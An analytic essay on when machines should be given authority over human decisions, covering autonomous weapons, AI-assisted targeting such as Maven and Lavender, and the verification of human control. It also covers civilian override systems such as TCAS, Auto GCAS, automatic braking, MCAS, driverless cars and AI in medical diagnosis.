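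Neither people's trust nor the passage of time is a good measure of whether a machine should get a wider permission. Trust still matters in other ways. Patients won't use a service they distrust, and voters can shut it down. Officials also have to trust a company's reports or check them. The yearly review that President Trump ordered for the Pentagon's weapons directive will be useful if officials bring test results to it, and much less useful if they have only had another year to get used to the weapons.

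### Releasing the human

Bosch, Kazman and colleagues interviewed 18 senior practitioners in March and April 2026 about how their organisations establish trust in AI (*Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, 2026). They chose people from varied industries, so the interviews show a range of views but not how common each is. Nearly all participants treated a human in the loop as the current default, and many expected to move to a human on the loop.

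An engineer who works on underwater vehicles for energy companies described a process much like a staged permit. He said people should be in the loop at the start, and as confidence in the system grows, "we can incrementally release the human". He also described a team that extended a vehicle's autonomy without rerunning its controlled tests, relying on trust built with the earlier version. After the third obstacle, the $5 million vehicle went off course and triggered its own emergency stop.

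A software architect working on driver assistance said that his field didn't yet have the methods to show that a system meets his target of one failure in 100 million hours. Bosch and colleagues suggest, as a hypothesis for others to test, that trouble starts when a machine is given more authority than the checks around it can support, and that adding more checks than its authority requires mostly wastes money.

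A participant who works on defence surveillance is limited by national law, which requires human responsibility for lethal decisions by autonomous systems. His organisation can't release humans from that responsibility, however well its technology performs, but he expected a war to change this quickly.

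## How combat pressure moves decisions to machines

Armies at war often give weapons more authority without the kind of case count that Utah's officials made before they considered letting software renew prescriptions alone. They may do it for reasons that don't depend on how well the weapon chooses its targets: people are too slow, a radio link has failed, there are too many targets to check, or they expect the enemy to do it first.

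### Missiles that arrive too fast

The Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that US warships have carried since 1980 as a last defence against missiles. In automatic mode it finds, tracks and fires at incoming objects by itself. In January 2024 the destroyer USS Gravely used one against a Houthi missile that had come within about a mile (1.6 kilometres). At 300 metres per second, a typical speed for a subsonic cruise missile, it would have hit the ship in

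1,600 ÷ 300 ≈ 5 seconds

The Aegis combat system on US destroyers fires missiles with a much longer range, which gives its crew more time, but an enemy can use up that time by firing several missiles at once. If eight missiles come over the horizon 24 kilometres away, they will arrive in 80 seconds. That gives the crew ten seconds for each missile, and less after subtracting the flight time of the ship's own missiles.

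*Army of None* (2018), by former Army Ranger Paul Scharre, describes how crews write rules in advance about which objects Aegis may attack. In most modes someone must still approve the shot, but in Auto-Special mode Aegis fires at anything that fits the rules unless someone stops it.

The Navy tested these weapons but never needed to show that they identify targets better than a sailor, because no sailor could do the job in time. That is a good reason to automate the shot. Few harmless objects fly straight at a warship at 300 metres per second, and the crew can switch the weapon off when the danger has passed. Mistakes still happen. In February 1991, the battleship Missouri released chaff, metal strips that confuse radar. The Phalanx on a nearby frigate, the Jarrett, was in automatic mode and fired at the chaff, hitting the Missouri with four rounds.

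The argument from speed applies only when waiting is likely to be fatal. It doesn't justify an automatic attack on a bridge, because there is time for a person to decide.

### Drones that lose their link

Most drones need a continuous link to an operator, which CSIS calls the tether. If jamming, hills or distance cut the link, the drone usually crashes or drifts off course. Designers can instead let the drone finish the attack without an operator.

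An invented example shows why commanders want this. An army launches 100 drones, and 60 lose their link near the target. Pilots hit with 80% of the drones they can still control. Software hits with only 50% of the others:

drones that need a link: 40 × 0.8 = 32 hits

drones that can finish alone: 32 + 60 × 0.5 = 62 hits

The software is much worse than the pilots but nearly doubles the number of hits, because the other 60 drones would otherwise be wasted. If a tenth of those 60 hit something the pilots would have spared, the army makes six wrongful attacks to gain 30 hits. A commander could accept that trade without asking whether the software is as good as a person.

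How often software really selects the target is harder to establish, because people use the word "autonomous" for three different abilities:

| What the software does | Who selects the target | Evidence of use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Follows a target after the link fails | The operator, beforehand | The US Switchblade 600 can do this, according to Just Security |
| Recognises possible targets and shows them to the operator | The operator | Routine in Ukraine, according to CSIS |
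| Searches for a target, chooses it and attacks | The software | Reported for Russia's V2U drone and for the attack near Bakhmut |

Just Security writes that Ukrainian intelligence called the V2U drone autonomous after Russia deployed it in February 2025, and that the drone can reportedly select and attack targets without an operator. CSIS is inconsistent, stating in one place that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy and in another that Russia is fielding fully autonomous systems. Perhaps the V2U can select and attack targets on its own, but not reliably.

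Air Force Times reported that Matviyuk, a Ukrainian developer, said automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because they are camouflaged. Every Ukrainian drone company that the reporters spoke to said it left the final decision to strike to a person. In Ukraine's June 2025 attack on Russian airfields, operators selected the targets on their screens, though the drones could adjust their flight and identify targets after losing the signal.

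So software in this war probably completes many attacks that people started but selects relatively few targets by itself. But nobody has published a count, and both drone makers and intelligence services have reasons to exaggerate.

Both armies also avoid jamming by flying drones controlled through a long optical fibre that unreels behind them. The fibre limits the drone's range and can snag, but the operator stays in control until impact. A former Pentagon official whose office rewrote the US weapons directive argued in War on the Rocks that electronic warfare had shown AI-enabled weapons to be necessary. Some automatic guidance may well be necessary, but software that follows a target chosen by a person already allows many attacks to succeed that jamming would otherwise stop.

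### More targets than people can check

Targeting software can take over much of a decision even when a human still has to approve it. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told Congress that analysts had typically spent 16-hour days watching drone video for tiny anomalies. He gave their fatigue as a reason for building Maven, the software that US forces now use to find targets and plan strikes (Stanley, 2026). But when software produces candidate targets faster, an army has to hire more reviewers, leave some candidates alone or spend less time on each.

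In Gaza, the Israeli army reportedly spent little time checking targets that a machine had marked. The journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers for *'Lavender'* (2024), published by +972 Magazine. They said that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer said that he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that it was a man.

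According to these officers, the army did test Lavender first. Staff checked a sample of several hundred people and found that the system was right about 90% of them, and the army then authorised its wide use. If the sample was representative, the number of people wrongly marked was about

37,000 × 0.10 = 3,700

A 10% error rate is about 30 times the break-even rate in the earlier air-strike example, so careful review is very valuable. If the officers' account is right, the army cut the review to 20 seconds when the system still badly needed it.

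The Israeli army denied this account. It said it did not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one, that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. The officers' claims are about what happened in practice, so a written procedure can't disprove them. The army hasn't released any records of how long analysts spent on each target, which could disprove the claims.

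In the 2026 war in Iran, US forces reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as they could process before they had Maven, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026). The Pentagon's AI chief said in a sworn declaration that Maven, with help from xAI's model Grok, had been used to send "over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours". The monitoring group Airwars counted 17,000 targets of US and Israeli forces in 40 days.

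A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds, but that doesn't mean that each got 86 seconds of attention. If 50 teams worked around the clock, each target could have had

50 × 24 ÷ 1,000 = 1.2 hours

Officials had also been developing some targets for years, so the pace alone can't show that the review was inadequate. The Pentagon has not published how many people reviewed the targets or how long they took.

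### The school in Minab

The strike on the girls' school in Iran is the best-documented failure of that review. On 28 February two US cruise missiles hit the school, in the city of Minab, and killed 157 people, 123 of them children, according to a United Nations fact-finding mission. The building had once been part of the military base next door. News reports describe a series of missed chances to notice the change:

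1. In 2019 an analyst recorded that the site had changed, but in a tool with no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.
2. The targeting platform showed alerts that the intelligence was years old. Senior officials ignored them for "expediency", CNN's sources said, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).
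3. Maven recommended the site because military records still listed it as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and some staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Bloomberg's sources said this, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).
4. Specialists in civilian harm never assessed the site, which Bloomberg linked partly to staff cuts.

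The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military investigation found the United States responsible, although President Trump had suggested that Iran could be to blame. The White House claimed that all the campaign's targets were legitimate, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded US forces in the region, acknowledged the use of AI tools but insisted that humans approved the strike, according to Particle.news' *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School*. As of 23 October, the Pentagon had not published its investigation.

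Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported that people familiar with the strike blamed humans. They may be right, since a slow process run entirely by people could have used the same outdated record. But Cooper's point that humans approved the strike is not very reassuring, because approval protects civilians only if the person approving can find out what the software got wrong. Comparing current satellite images with older ones would have shown new walls and a separate entrance, but the rush to supply targets made it less likely that anyone would have time to do this.

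US Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). That could be a good use of AI. Software could compare old and new images of every proposed target and stop the process when a building has changed, as long as commanders can't dismiss the warning to save time.

### Expecting the enemy to go first

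A country may also remove people from decisions because it expects its enemy to do the same. Whether this is rational depends on what the country would gain. The table gives invented scores for how well a country does, where higher is better.

| The country's choice | Case A: rival keeps people in control | Case A: rival removes them | Case B: rival keeps people in control | Case B: rival removes them |
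| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep people in control | 3 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Remove them | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

In case A, the country does better by removing people whatever its rival does. If both countries reason this way, each scores 1 when each could have scored 3. In case B, weapons without human control cause enough accidents that the country would rather keep people in control if its rival did too. Let p be the probability that the rival keeps them. Keeping people is the better choice when

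4p > 3p + (1 − p), so p > 1/2

So even a country that prefers restraint will abandon it if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. Proof of the rival's restraint would solve the problem in case B, but in case A it wouldn't help without some penalty for cheating.

CSIS argues that the United States shouldn't wait, because Russia learns from every engagement and "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture." It adds that a single small attack drone can need three to six people, including a pilot, an engineer and a commander who decides whether to attack. That makes automation very attractive, but most of the reduction in crew could come from automating flight, navigation and coordination. Delta, the Ukrainian software that CSIS praises most, connects drones and sensors and helps units share information, so its success doesn't show that Ukraine would gain much by also removing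 the commander's decision. If software still misses more than half of the targets, the situation may be closer to case B than people who make the rivalry argument assume.

### A limit that is only a setting

In Case B, both countries have a reason to want proof, but proof is hard to get. Satellites can photograph missile silos, but a drone that waits for approval looks exactly like one that doesn't. A soldier might also switch a drone between its supervised and autonomous modes in seconds.

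Inspecting the software wouldn't solve this. Armies won't show rivals the code that guides their weapons, because seeing it would help the rivals defeat them. Even if they did, they could load a different version after the inspectors left.

Investigating an attack afterwards may not establish whether a person or the machine chose the target either. A 2021 United Nations report described the use of Turkish Kargu-2 drones in Libya without a data link to the operator. Some analysts concluded that the drones had been fully autonomous, but the manufacturer disputed this. A drone that attacks without a link may have chosen its own target or may be following one that an operator chose earlier.

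Domestic overseers also have trouble finding out how the military uses AI. NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used* describes members of Congress who lacked basic information about the Iran war. One Republican on the Armed Services Committee said he was confident that a human was in the loop, but his confidence doesn't establish that one was. A researcher told Small Wars Journal that the Pentagon can quietly revise its own directives.

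If a setting is all that separates the two kinds of weapon, it matters who may change it. For the planned Autonomous Warfare Command, this is still unclear. When Defense Secretary Hegseth announced the command on 30 September 2026, he didn't specify who could authorise drones to attack without approval, according to *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Vincent also reported that the Pentagon's November memo says the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress doesn't pass the necessary legislation. In context, these authorities seem to be powers to buy equipment and manage forces, not permission for weapons to fire.

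Under the 2023 directive, senior officials outside any such command decide whether to approve new autonomous weapons. An updated version should keep this rule, because the command's mission is to build and field unmanned weapons quickly, and its commander would have a strong reason to approve them.

### What the remedies can do

The Senate committee's draft defence bill would require logs of target selection. To be useful for checking human control, the logs should also show what the operator saw and how long they took to decide. An investigator could learn a great deal about human control from a record of a thousand approvals at 20 seconds each.

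Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a way for rival countries to use such logs in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013). After an attack, an army would seal its record and give an international body only a hash, a short code computed from the record. Any later change to the record would change the code. If another country questioned the attack, the army could open the record to inspectors, who would recompute the code to check that nobody had altered it. This protects most military secrets, but it can't show that the army recorded the attack honestly or that it recorded every attack.

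The committee's proposed register of failures and near misses would help the Pentagon find recurring faults. But Just Security notes that few of the proposals in Congress specifically require reports of civilian harm or of people relying too heavily on AI. Under a narrow definition of system failure, the Minab strike might not count, because Maven may have worked as designed with an outdated record.

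A bipartisan House bill would require commanders, for five years, to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source, except in missile defence, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). This is a good idea, but it has a serious gap, because the database that listed the school as a military site was presumably a non-AI source and could have met the requirement. The bill should require the second source to be recent and independent of the first.

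Combat pressure lets armies skip the question of whether a weapon makes more errors than trained people. Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill would prohibit autonomous weapons from using lethal force without appropriate human judgment, but let the defence secretary waive the ban in extraordinary circumstances if the weapon's error rate was no higher than that of trained people. The Senate committee adopted the prohibition without the waiver.

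Limits on area, duration and target type work even when nobody is watching the weapon. Suppose a drone flies at 20 metres per second and its camera covers a strip 200 metres wide. The area it can search is

in 10 minutes: 20 × 600 × 200 = 2.4 square kilometres

in 6 hours: 20 × 21,600 × 200 = 86.4 square kilometres

The shorter flight covers far less ground and leaves less time for the commander's judgment to go out of date. A time limit is also more reliable than a boundary on a map, because a drone may be unable to detect that it has crossed the boundary if the enemy has jammed its satellite navigation.

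An army can change a time limit in software as easily as a firing mode, so outsiders can trust these limits most when the hardware enforces them. For example, a drone with a ten-minute battery can't search for six hours, and Israel's Harpy, which homes in on radar signals, can't pick out a person on foot. Inspectors could check both limits by examining captured drones or wreckage, but they would learn very little from a camera-guided drone with a large battery about who chose its targets.

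## When the machine's decision prevails over the human's

Machine priority is a rule or design under which a machine's decision prevails over a person's in a defined situation. Under international procedures in force since 2003, airline pilots must follow a machine's instruction when it conflicts with the air traffic controller's. In this situation, civil aviation has given machines more authority than most armies have, and it did so openly, whereas armies have mostly expanded machines' authority in a hurry and in secret.

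### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner with 69 people aboard and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. Both had TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that tracks nearby aircraft by their radio transponders and tells the pilots to climb or descend if a collision is close. When both aircraft have it, the units coordinate so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend.

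The German accident investigator reconstructed the last minute in BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004):

| Time before collision | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 50 seconds | TCAS warned both crews of nearby traffic |
| 43 seconds | The controller told the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 seconds | TCAS told the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's crew had already started down, and the Boeing's crew obeyed |
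| 33 seconds | A Tupolev co-pilot pointed out that the system was telling them to climb. The captain replied that the controller was guiding them down |
| 29 seconds | The controller repeated the order to descend |
| 8 seconds | TCAS told the Tupolev to climb faster |

The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, and all 71 people died.

The controller didn't know that TCAS had instructed the Tupolev's crew to climb, because the system sent its instructions only to the cockpits. He was covering two workstations alone while a colleague rested, and his visual collision alarm was unavailable during maintenance. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger two minutes ahead but couldn't reach him by telephone.

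The rules, which BFU found incomplete and partly contradictory, were little help to the Tupolev's crew. According to DW, a Eurocontrol manager said after the crash that the guidance sent to every country in 1997 was for pilots to follow TCAS, while a Russian transport official said that European rules set no priority and left the decision to the captain. Seventeen months before the crash, two Japanese airliners with 677 people aboard had nearly collided in the same way, when one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS.

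If both crews over Überlingen had obeyed the controller, the Boeing would have stayed level and the Tupolev would probably have passed below it. If both had obeyed TCAS, one would have climbed and the other descended. Either rule would have been better than letting each captain choose. But TCAS is the better choice in the last half minute because it updates its data about once a second. BFU recommended that Swiss radar displays update at least every eight seconds, and an aircraft descending at 2,000 feet a minute loses about 270 feet in eight seconds.

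### What the rule gives the machine

Three months after the crash, BFU asked the UN's civil aviation body, ICAO, to require pilots to follow TCAS whatever the controller said. ICAO now instructs pilots, in its *Procedures for Air Navigation Services*, to follow TCAS immediately, even if the controller has ordered something else, and never to manoeuvre in the opposite direction. This does not apply if obeying TCAS would endanger the aircraft, and warnings of a stall or nearby ground take priority over it.

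European law imposes the same duty, and Britain has kept it. Under the UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, once a pilot reports such an instruction, the controller may not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over. Until then, the controller also isn't responsible for keeping the affected aircraft apart. This follows the HAVEit principle, because the controller loses responsibility along with authority.

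A TCAS instruction overrides the controller's, but a pilot still has to move the controls. The same ICAO procedures preserve the pilot's "full authority" to choose the best way of avoiding a collision, which is hard to reconcile with the duty to follow the TCAS instruction at once. The most sensible reading is that pilots may refuse when they know about a danger that TCAS can't detect, but not because they prefer the controller's plan.

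ICAO notes that some pilots ignore TCAS instructions or do the opposite, though the instructions usually come only 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft are closest. Engineers responded by making a later version of TCAS better at reversing its instructions when one aircraft is moving the wrong way. Airbus has also connected TCAS to the autopilot on some aircraft, and SESAR, a European air traffic research programme, studied doing this on every aircraft type. The autopilot then carries out the instruction while the pilot supervises, so the pilot moves from being in the loop to being on the loop.

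### A fighter that pulls itself up

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the US Air Force's F-16 can take control of the aircraft without the pilot's approval. It compares the aircraft's position and predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to reach the point where a hard pull-up would be too late, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up at five times the force of gravity, then returns control to the pilot.

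Automatic recovery is meant for pilots who have passed out, become disoriented or concentrated too long on a target. Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* describes a student who lost consciousness in a tight turn and fell from an altitude of more than three miles to below 4,400 feet. He was less than four seconds from hitting the ground when the aircraft recovered by itself.

The system has three requirements, in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last because pilots would stop trusting a system that interfered with normal flying, and would switch it off.

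Test pilots at first wanted to be able to override the automatic ground collision avoidance system at any time. But NLR's *Increasing implementation of Auto Ground Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto-GCAS on civilian airliners)* reports that a 0.3-second override could make the aircraft lose hundreds of feet of height. The engineers therefore stopped the pilot from rolling or turning the aircraft during a recovery. The pilot can still pull up harder, and can cancel the recovery by pressing a paddle switch or pushing the stick with about nine kilograms of force. A confused or unconscious pilot is unlikely to do either by accident.

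There was plenty of evidence that the programme was needed. F-16s flew into the ground 34 times between 1992 and 2004, killing 24 people, according to DefenceTalk. The programme had stalled earlier because an Air Force study seemed to count against it. Pete Mapes, an Air Force doctor and pilot, reviewed that study in 2003 and found that it listed accidents but not flying hours, so it couldn't give an accident rate. With the hours added, he concluded that slow reactions and incapacitated pilots explained most deaths in fighters.

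Testers then recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. By the exposure formula, the highest failure rate consistent with that record, at 95% confidence, is

3.00 ÷ 1,670 ≈ 0.18%

This applies only to conditions like those in the tests. The system entered service in 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, a page from around 2020, credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The Air Force had expected it to save ten lives over the F-16's remaining service. EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* adds three F-22s to the count. The count is convincing because cockpit recordings show what the pilot and the system each did.

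More air forces are adopting it. The US Navy will put it on two of its carrier jets, according to Aviation Week. On 2 December 2026, Walla's *בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* reported that Lockheed Martin would supply it for Israel's F-16s for tens of millions of dollars.

### The same idea in a light aircraft

A version for small private aircraft prevented crashes almost as well but took over needlessly much more often. In *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System*, Hook, Urban and colleagues (2025) simulated more than 60,000 conditions, and the system protected the aircraft in 98.5% of them. They then applied it to records of more than 8,000 real flights. It would have taken over needlessly on more than 30% of them, mostly near airports, where a normal landing looks a lot like flying into the ground.

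Suppose that one flight in 100,000 would hit the ground without the system (an invented figure). In a million flights, the system would prevent about ten crashes and needlessly interrupt at least 300,000 flights. If one in 30,000 of those interruptions caused a fatal crash, the benefit would disappear. Hook and colleagues concluded that the system needs further tuning.

Airliners have long had ground warnings that leave the response to the pilots. AeroSafety World (2008) described a proposal for airliners that would recover by themselves if the crew had failed to respond and only seconds remained before impact. Pilots would at first have a switch to disable the system, and later models would omit the switch once data from millions of flights had shown trouble-free operation. But three million clean flights would only show a failure rate below about one in a million flights, and designers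 aim for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. The data would be a good test for false activations but would provide only weak evidence about rare sensor faults.

### Defibrillators

The defibrillator on an airport wall decides whether a person should get a shock, a decision doctors once had to make. A bystander sticks two pads to an unconscious person's chest, and the machine analyses the heart's rhythm. It prepares a shock only if a shock could correct that rhythm. With most models, the bystander then presses a button to deliver the shock, while fully automatic models deliver it themselves. With either type, the bystander can't deliver a shock if the machine decides against one.

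Makers can test how a defibrillator decides whether to shock before anyone's life depends on it, using recorded heart rhythms that cardiologists have labelled. In 1997 the American Heart Association recommended that the machines detect the main shockable rhythm more than 90% of the time and withhold a shock for more than 99% of normal rhythms. The second figure is stricter because a shock can stop a healthy heart.

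The Public Access Defibrillation Trial (2004) trained volunteers at about 1,000 sites, such as shopping centres and apartment blocks. Volunteers at half the sites learned only resuscitation, while the rest also had defibrillators. Thirty people survived a cardiac arrest at the sites with defibrillators, compared with 15 at the others. The machines delivered no inappropriate shocks.

Implanted defibrillators have more authority, since they shock without anybody's approval. They also activate falsely more often, in many cases because they classify a fast but harmless rhythm as deadly. Arthur Moss and colleagues (2012) tested different settings on the same hardware in 1,500 patients. Compared with the usual settings, waiting for a faster heartbeat before acting led to far fewer unnecessary treatments and about half as many deaths.

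### Emergency braking and a later deadline

Automatic emergency braking takes over from a driver who hasn't reacted. Jessica Cicchino (2017) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that cars with a collision warning and automatic braking had about half as many rear-end crashes as the same models without them. The European Union has required the technology on all new cars since July 2024, and since July 2026 it must also respond to pedestrians and cyclists. Under the UN technical rules, a driver can interrupt the braking, for example by pressing the accelerator hard.

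The United States adopted a stricter standard in 2024. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) describes its requirements. A car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 miles per hour and must brake automatically for an imminent collision at up to 90. It must also detect pedestrians in the dark. Regulators estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives a year. Carmakers sued in January 2025, and the case has been on hold since the following month.

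Most carmakers have until September 2029 to meet the automatic emergency braking mandate, but on 24 November 2026 the government proposed moving the deadline to September 2031. The title of NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* makes the change sound final, though the public still has 60 days to comment. The agency said the technology hadn't progressed as much as expected and that 2025 models had trouble at high speed and in low light.

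Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) called the delay unnecessary. It pointed out that 90% of new cars already have some form of automatic braking, and that the same department is hurrying to approve driverless cars, which also rely on it. By the regulators' estimate, the rule would save 720 lives over two years, though the number lost to the delay depends on how many carmakers meet the standard early.

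False braking is the best argument for caution. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year. If every car braked hard for no reason once in 100,000 miles (an invented rate), that would mean about 32 million false stops a year, some with a lorry close behind. The rule already includes two tests for false braking, one driving over a steel plate and the other driving between parked cars. The agency has asked for more data and should publish what it receives, because neither side can settle the argument without knowing how often false braking happens.

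### The software that kept pushing

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how the plane handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose down in that situation. MCAS used only one of the plane's two sensors that measured the angle of the oncoming air.

On 29 October 2018, that sensor gave a false reading on Lion Air Flight 610. MCAS pushed the nose down, the captain used the trim switches to bring it back up, and a few seconds later MCAS pushed it down again. This happened more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea. On 10 March 2019, another false reading activated MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302. The two crashes killed 346 people.

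The pilots could override MCAS with two switches that cut power to the motor it used. A different Lion Air crew had used them to save the same aircraft the day before. But Boeing hadn't described MCAS in the pilots' manual, so the crew of Flight 610 had to work out what was wrong while alarms sounded. The Ethiopian crew knew about the switches and used them, but by then the aircraft was flying so fast that they couldn't turn the trim wheel by hand.

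Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond quickly. According to the US House Transportation Committee's 2020 report on the aircraft, federal guidance assumed a response within four seconds, but one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. Regulators allow such assumptions if they are reasonable, but Boeing had evidence that this one was not reasonable.

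Boeing's corrected software compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree. It acts only once each time the nose rises too high, and never pushes the nose down harder than the pilots can pull it up. Boeing could have taken these ordinary precautions before anyone died. Pilots' groups want more. In *Crew awareness of and authority over systems affecting flight path and energy*, ALPA Japan asks that new systems of this kind address only proven safety problems, and that pilots learn enough about their design to know what the automation is doing.

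### What the successes share

| System | Task | Time available | Evidence before adoption | Remaining override | Cost of a false activation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TCAS priority | Keep two aircraft apart | 15 to 35 seconds | About ten years of airline use | The pilot may refuse if obeying is unsafe | A short, unplanned climb or descent |
| Auto GCAS on the F-16 | Avoid the ground | A few seconds or less | 1,670 automatic recoveries | Paddle switch or a firm push | A sudden hard climb |
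| Public defibrillator | Decide whether to shock | Minutes, with survival falling in each one | Tests on labelled heart rhythms | The bystander can withhold a shock on most models, but can't order one | Rare, but possibly fatal |
| Emergency braking | Avoid or soften a crash | About a second or two | Crash records and track tests | Accelerator, under UN rules | A jolt, or a crash from behind |
| MCAS on the 737 MAX | Lower a nose that is too high | Four seconds assumed | Analysis that relied on fast pilots | Trim and cut-out switches | Loss of the aircraft |

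MCAS had a narrow task and left the pilots an override, so neither feature is enough to make machine priority safe. It differed from the successful systems in what it stood to gain and lose. Let p be the probability that the emergency is real, L the harm the machine prevents if it is, and c the harm of acting when it isn't. Acting is worthwhile when

p > c ÷ (c + L)

If a needless climb in an F-16 is a thousandth as bad as a crash, its collision-avoidance system should act when the chance of a crash exceeds about 0.1%. For MCAS, a false activation could destroy the aircraft, while a correct one mostly improved its handling. If that improvement was a hundredth as good as losing the aircraft was bad, MCAS should have activated only when the chance of being correct was at least 99% (both ratios are invented). MCAS relied on one sensor, which could not establish that level of certainty.

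The successful systems also act briefly, then stop or hand back control. Most of them take an action that a careful person would take when in doubt, such as braking or climbing. Defibrillators are the exception, and their designers compensated with a very strict test for false shocks. These cases give a regulator good reason to ask about false activations before asking how many lives a machine would save, though they are too few to prove a general rule.

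### Should people still be allowed to drive?

All these systems take over only for a moment. Robert Sparrow, the philosopher who argued against killer robots, and Mark Howard went much further in *When Human Beings Are Like Drunk Robots* (2017). They argued that selling driverless cars is wrong while the cars are more dangerous than human drivers, but that driving by hand should be illegal once the cars put other people at less risk than human drivers do. By then, they reasoned, a human driver would be like a robot as dangerous as a drunk driver, which we wouldn't allow on the road.

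The argument is stronger than it first sounds because it concerns the risk to others. Drivers endanger cyclists who never agreed to the risk, whereas mountain climbers mostly endanger themselves. Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers would, so the premise that machines drive more safely may already be true on the streets where those cars operate.

The evidence compares Waymo with the average driver, but a ban on human driving would also apply to sober, careful 50-year-olds, and nobody knows how much safer Waymo is than they are. A law based on that evidence could reasonably cover the centre of Phoenix but not a snowy farm track in Minnesota. Leaving people at the wheel and letting the car override them in emergencies would also provide some of the benefit without a ban.

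A country that banned human driving would also depend completely on its machines. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars stopped at intersections where the traffic lights had failed, and the company suspended its service. People could still drive that night, but after 20 years of a ban, few would know how. A government could prepare for this by keeping a reserve of trained drivers for ambulances and evacuations. That would be cheaper than letting everyone drive, but it wouldn't get a whole city moving.

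Regulators are making it easier to build cars that people can't drive, though no US proposal described here would forbid human driving. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) reports that on 26 June 2026 US regulators proposed dropping the requirement for a brake pedal or hand brake in vehicles designed never to have a human driver. Two days earlier, UN regulators announced that they had approved the draft global regulation on automated driving, which a working party had spent about five years preparing. A passenger in a car without a pedal has no override, so such a car needs stronger evidence of safety than one whose passenger can stop it.

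### Malpractice law and the vanishing diagnostician

Michael Froomkin, Ian Kerr and Joelle Pineau described how machines could push doctors out of diagnosis without any law requiring it. *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019) is a warning, and its argument goes roughly like this:

1. Malpractice law requires doctors to meet the standard of good current practice.
2. When software clearly diagnoses better than doctors, using it becomes part of that standard.
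3. A doctor who overrules the software and turns out to be wrong is then easy to sue.
4. Hospitals and insurers see little reason to pay for a doctor who only agrees with the software, so they stop.

US courts have already done something like step 2. In the 1932 *T.J. Hooper* case, a court held tugboat owners liable for lost barges because their tugs had no working radios to receive storm warnings, even though most tugs didn't carry radios at the time.

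The argument is weaker in the short term. Courts usually judge doctors by what other competent doctors do, which protects a doctor who follows normal practice and ignores a new machine. Some laws also reserve decisions for clinicians, however accurate the software is. But normal practice can change quickly once most hospitals buy the same product.

Froomkin and his co-authors worried most about what would happen after step 4. Doctors who no longer diagnosed would lose the skill, and their successors would never learn it. New training data would then consist largely of the machine's own diagnoses, and nobody would be left who could tell if those were wrong. They proposed changing the law to keep doctors meaningfully involved.

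There is some evidence of skill loss. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. Working without AI, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. The study wasn't randomised, and other changes, such as a heavier workload, could explain part of the drop. Pilots seem to lose some skills faster than others. In a 2014 simulator study of 16 airline pilots, Stephen Casner and colleagues found that the pilots' hand-flying held up fairly well, but they had more trouble keeping track of where they were and what to do next.

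Skill loss doesn't automatically outweigh a better machine. Suppose that software misdiagnoses 1% of patients and doctors misdiagnose 5%. After years of relying on the software, the doctors misdiagnose 15% when it is unavailable. If it is unavailable for a share u of patients, relying on it does more harm than good only when

0.01(1 − u) + 0.15u > 0.05, so u > 29%

Few hospitals would keep software that was often down. The greater danger is that the software becomes less accurate without anyone noticing, for example because a new scanner produces slightly different images. The software's error rate could rise from 1% to 10%, and doctors who err 15% of the time couldn't reliably detect the change.

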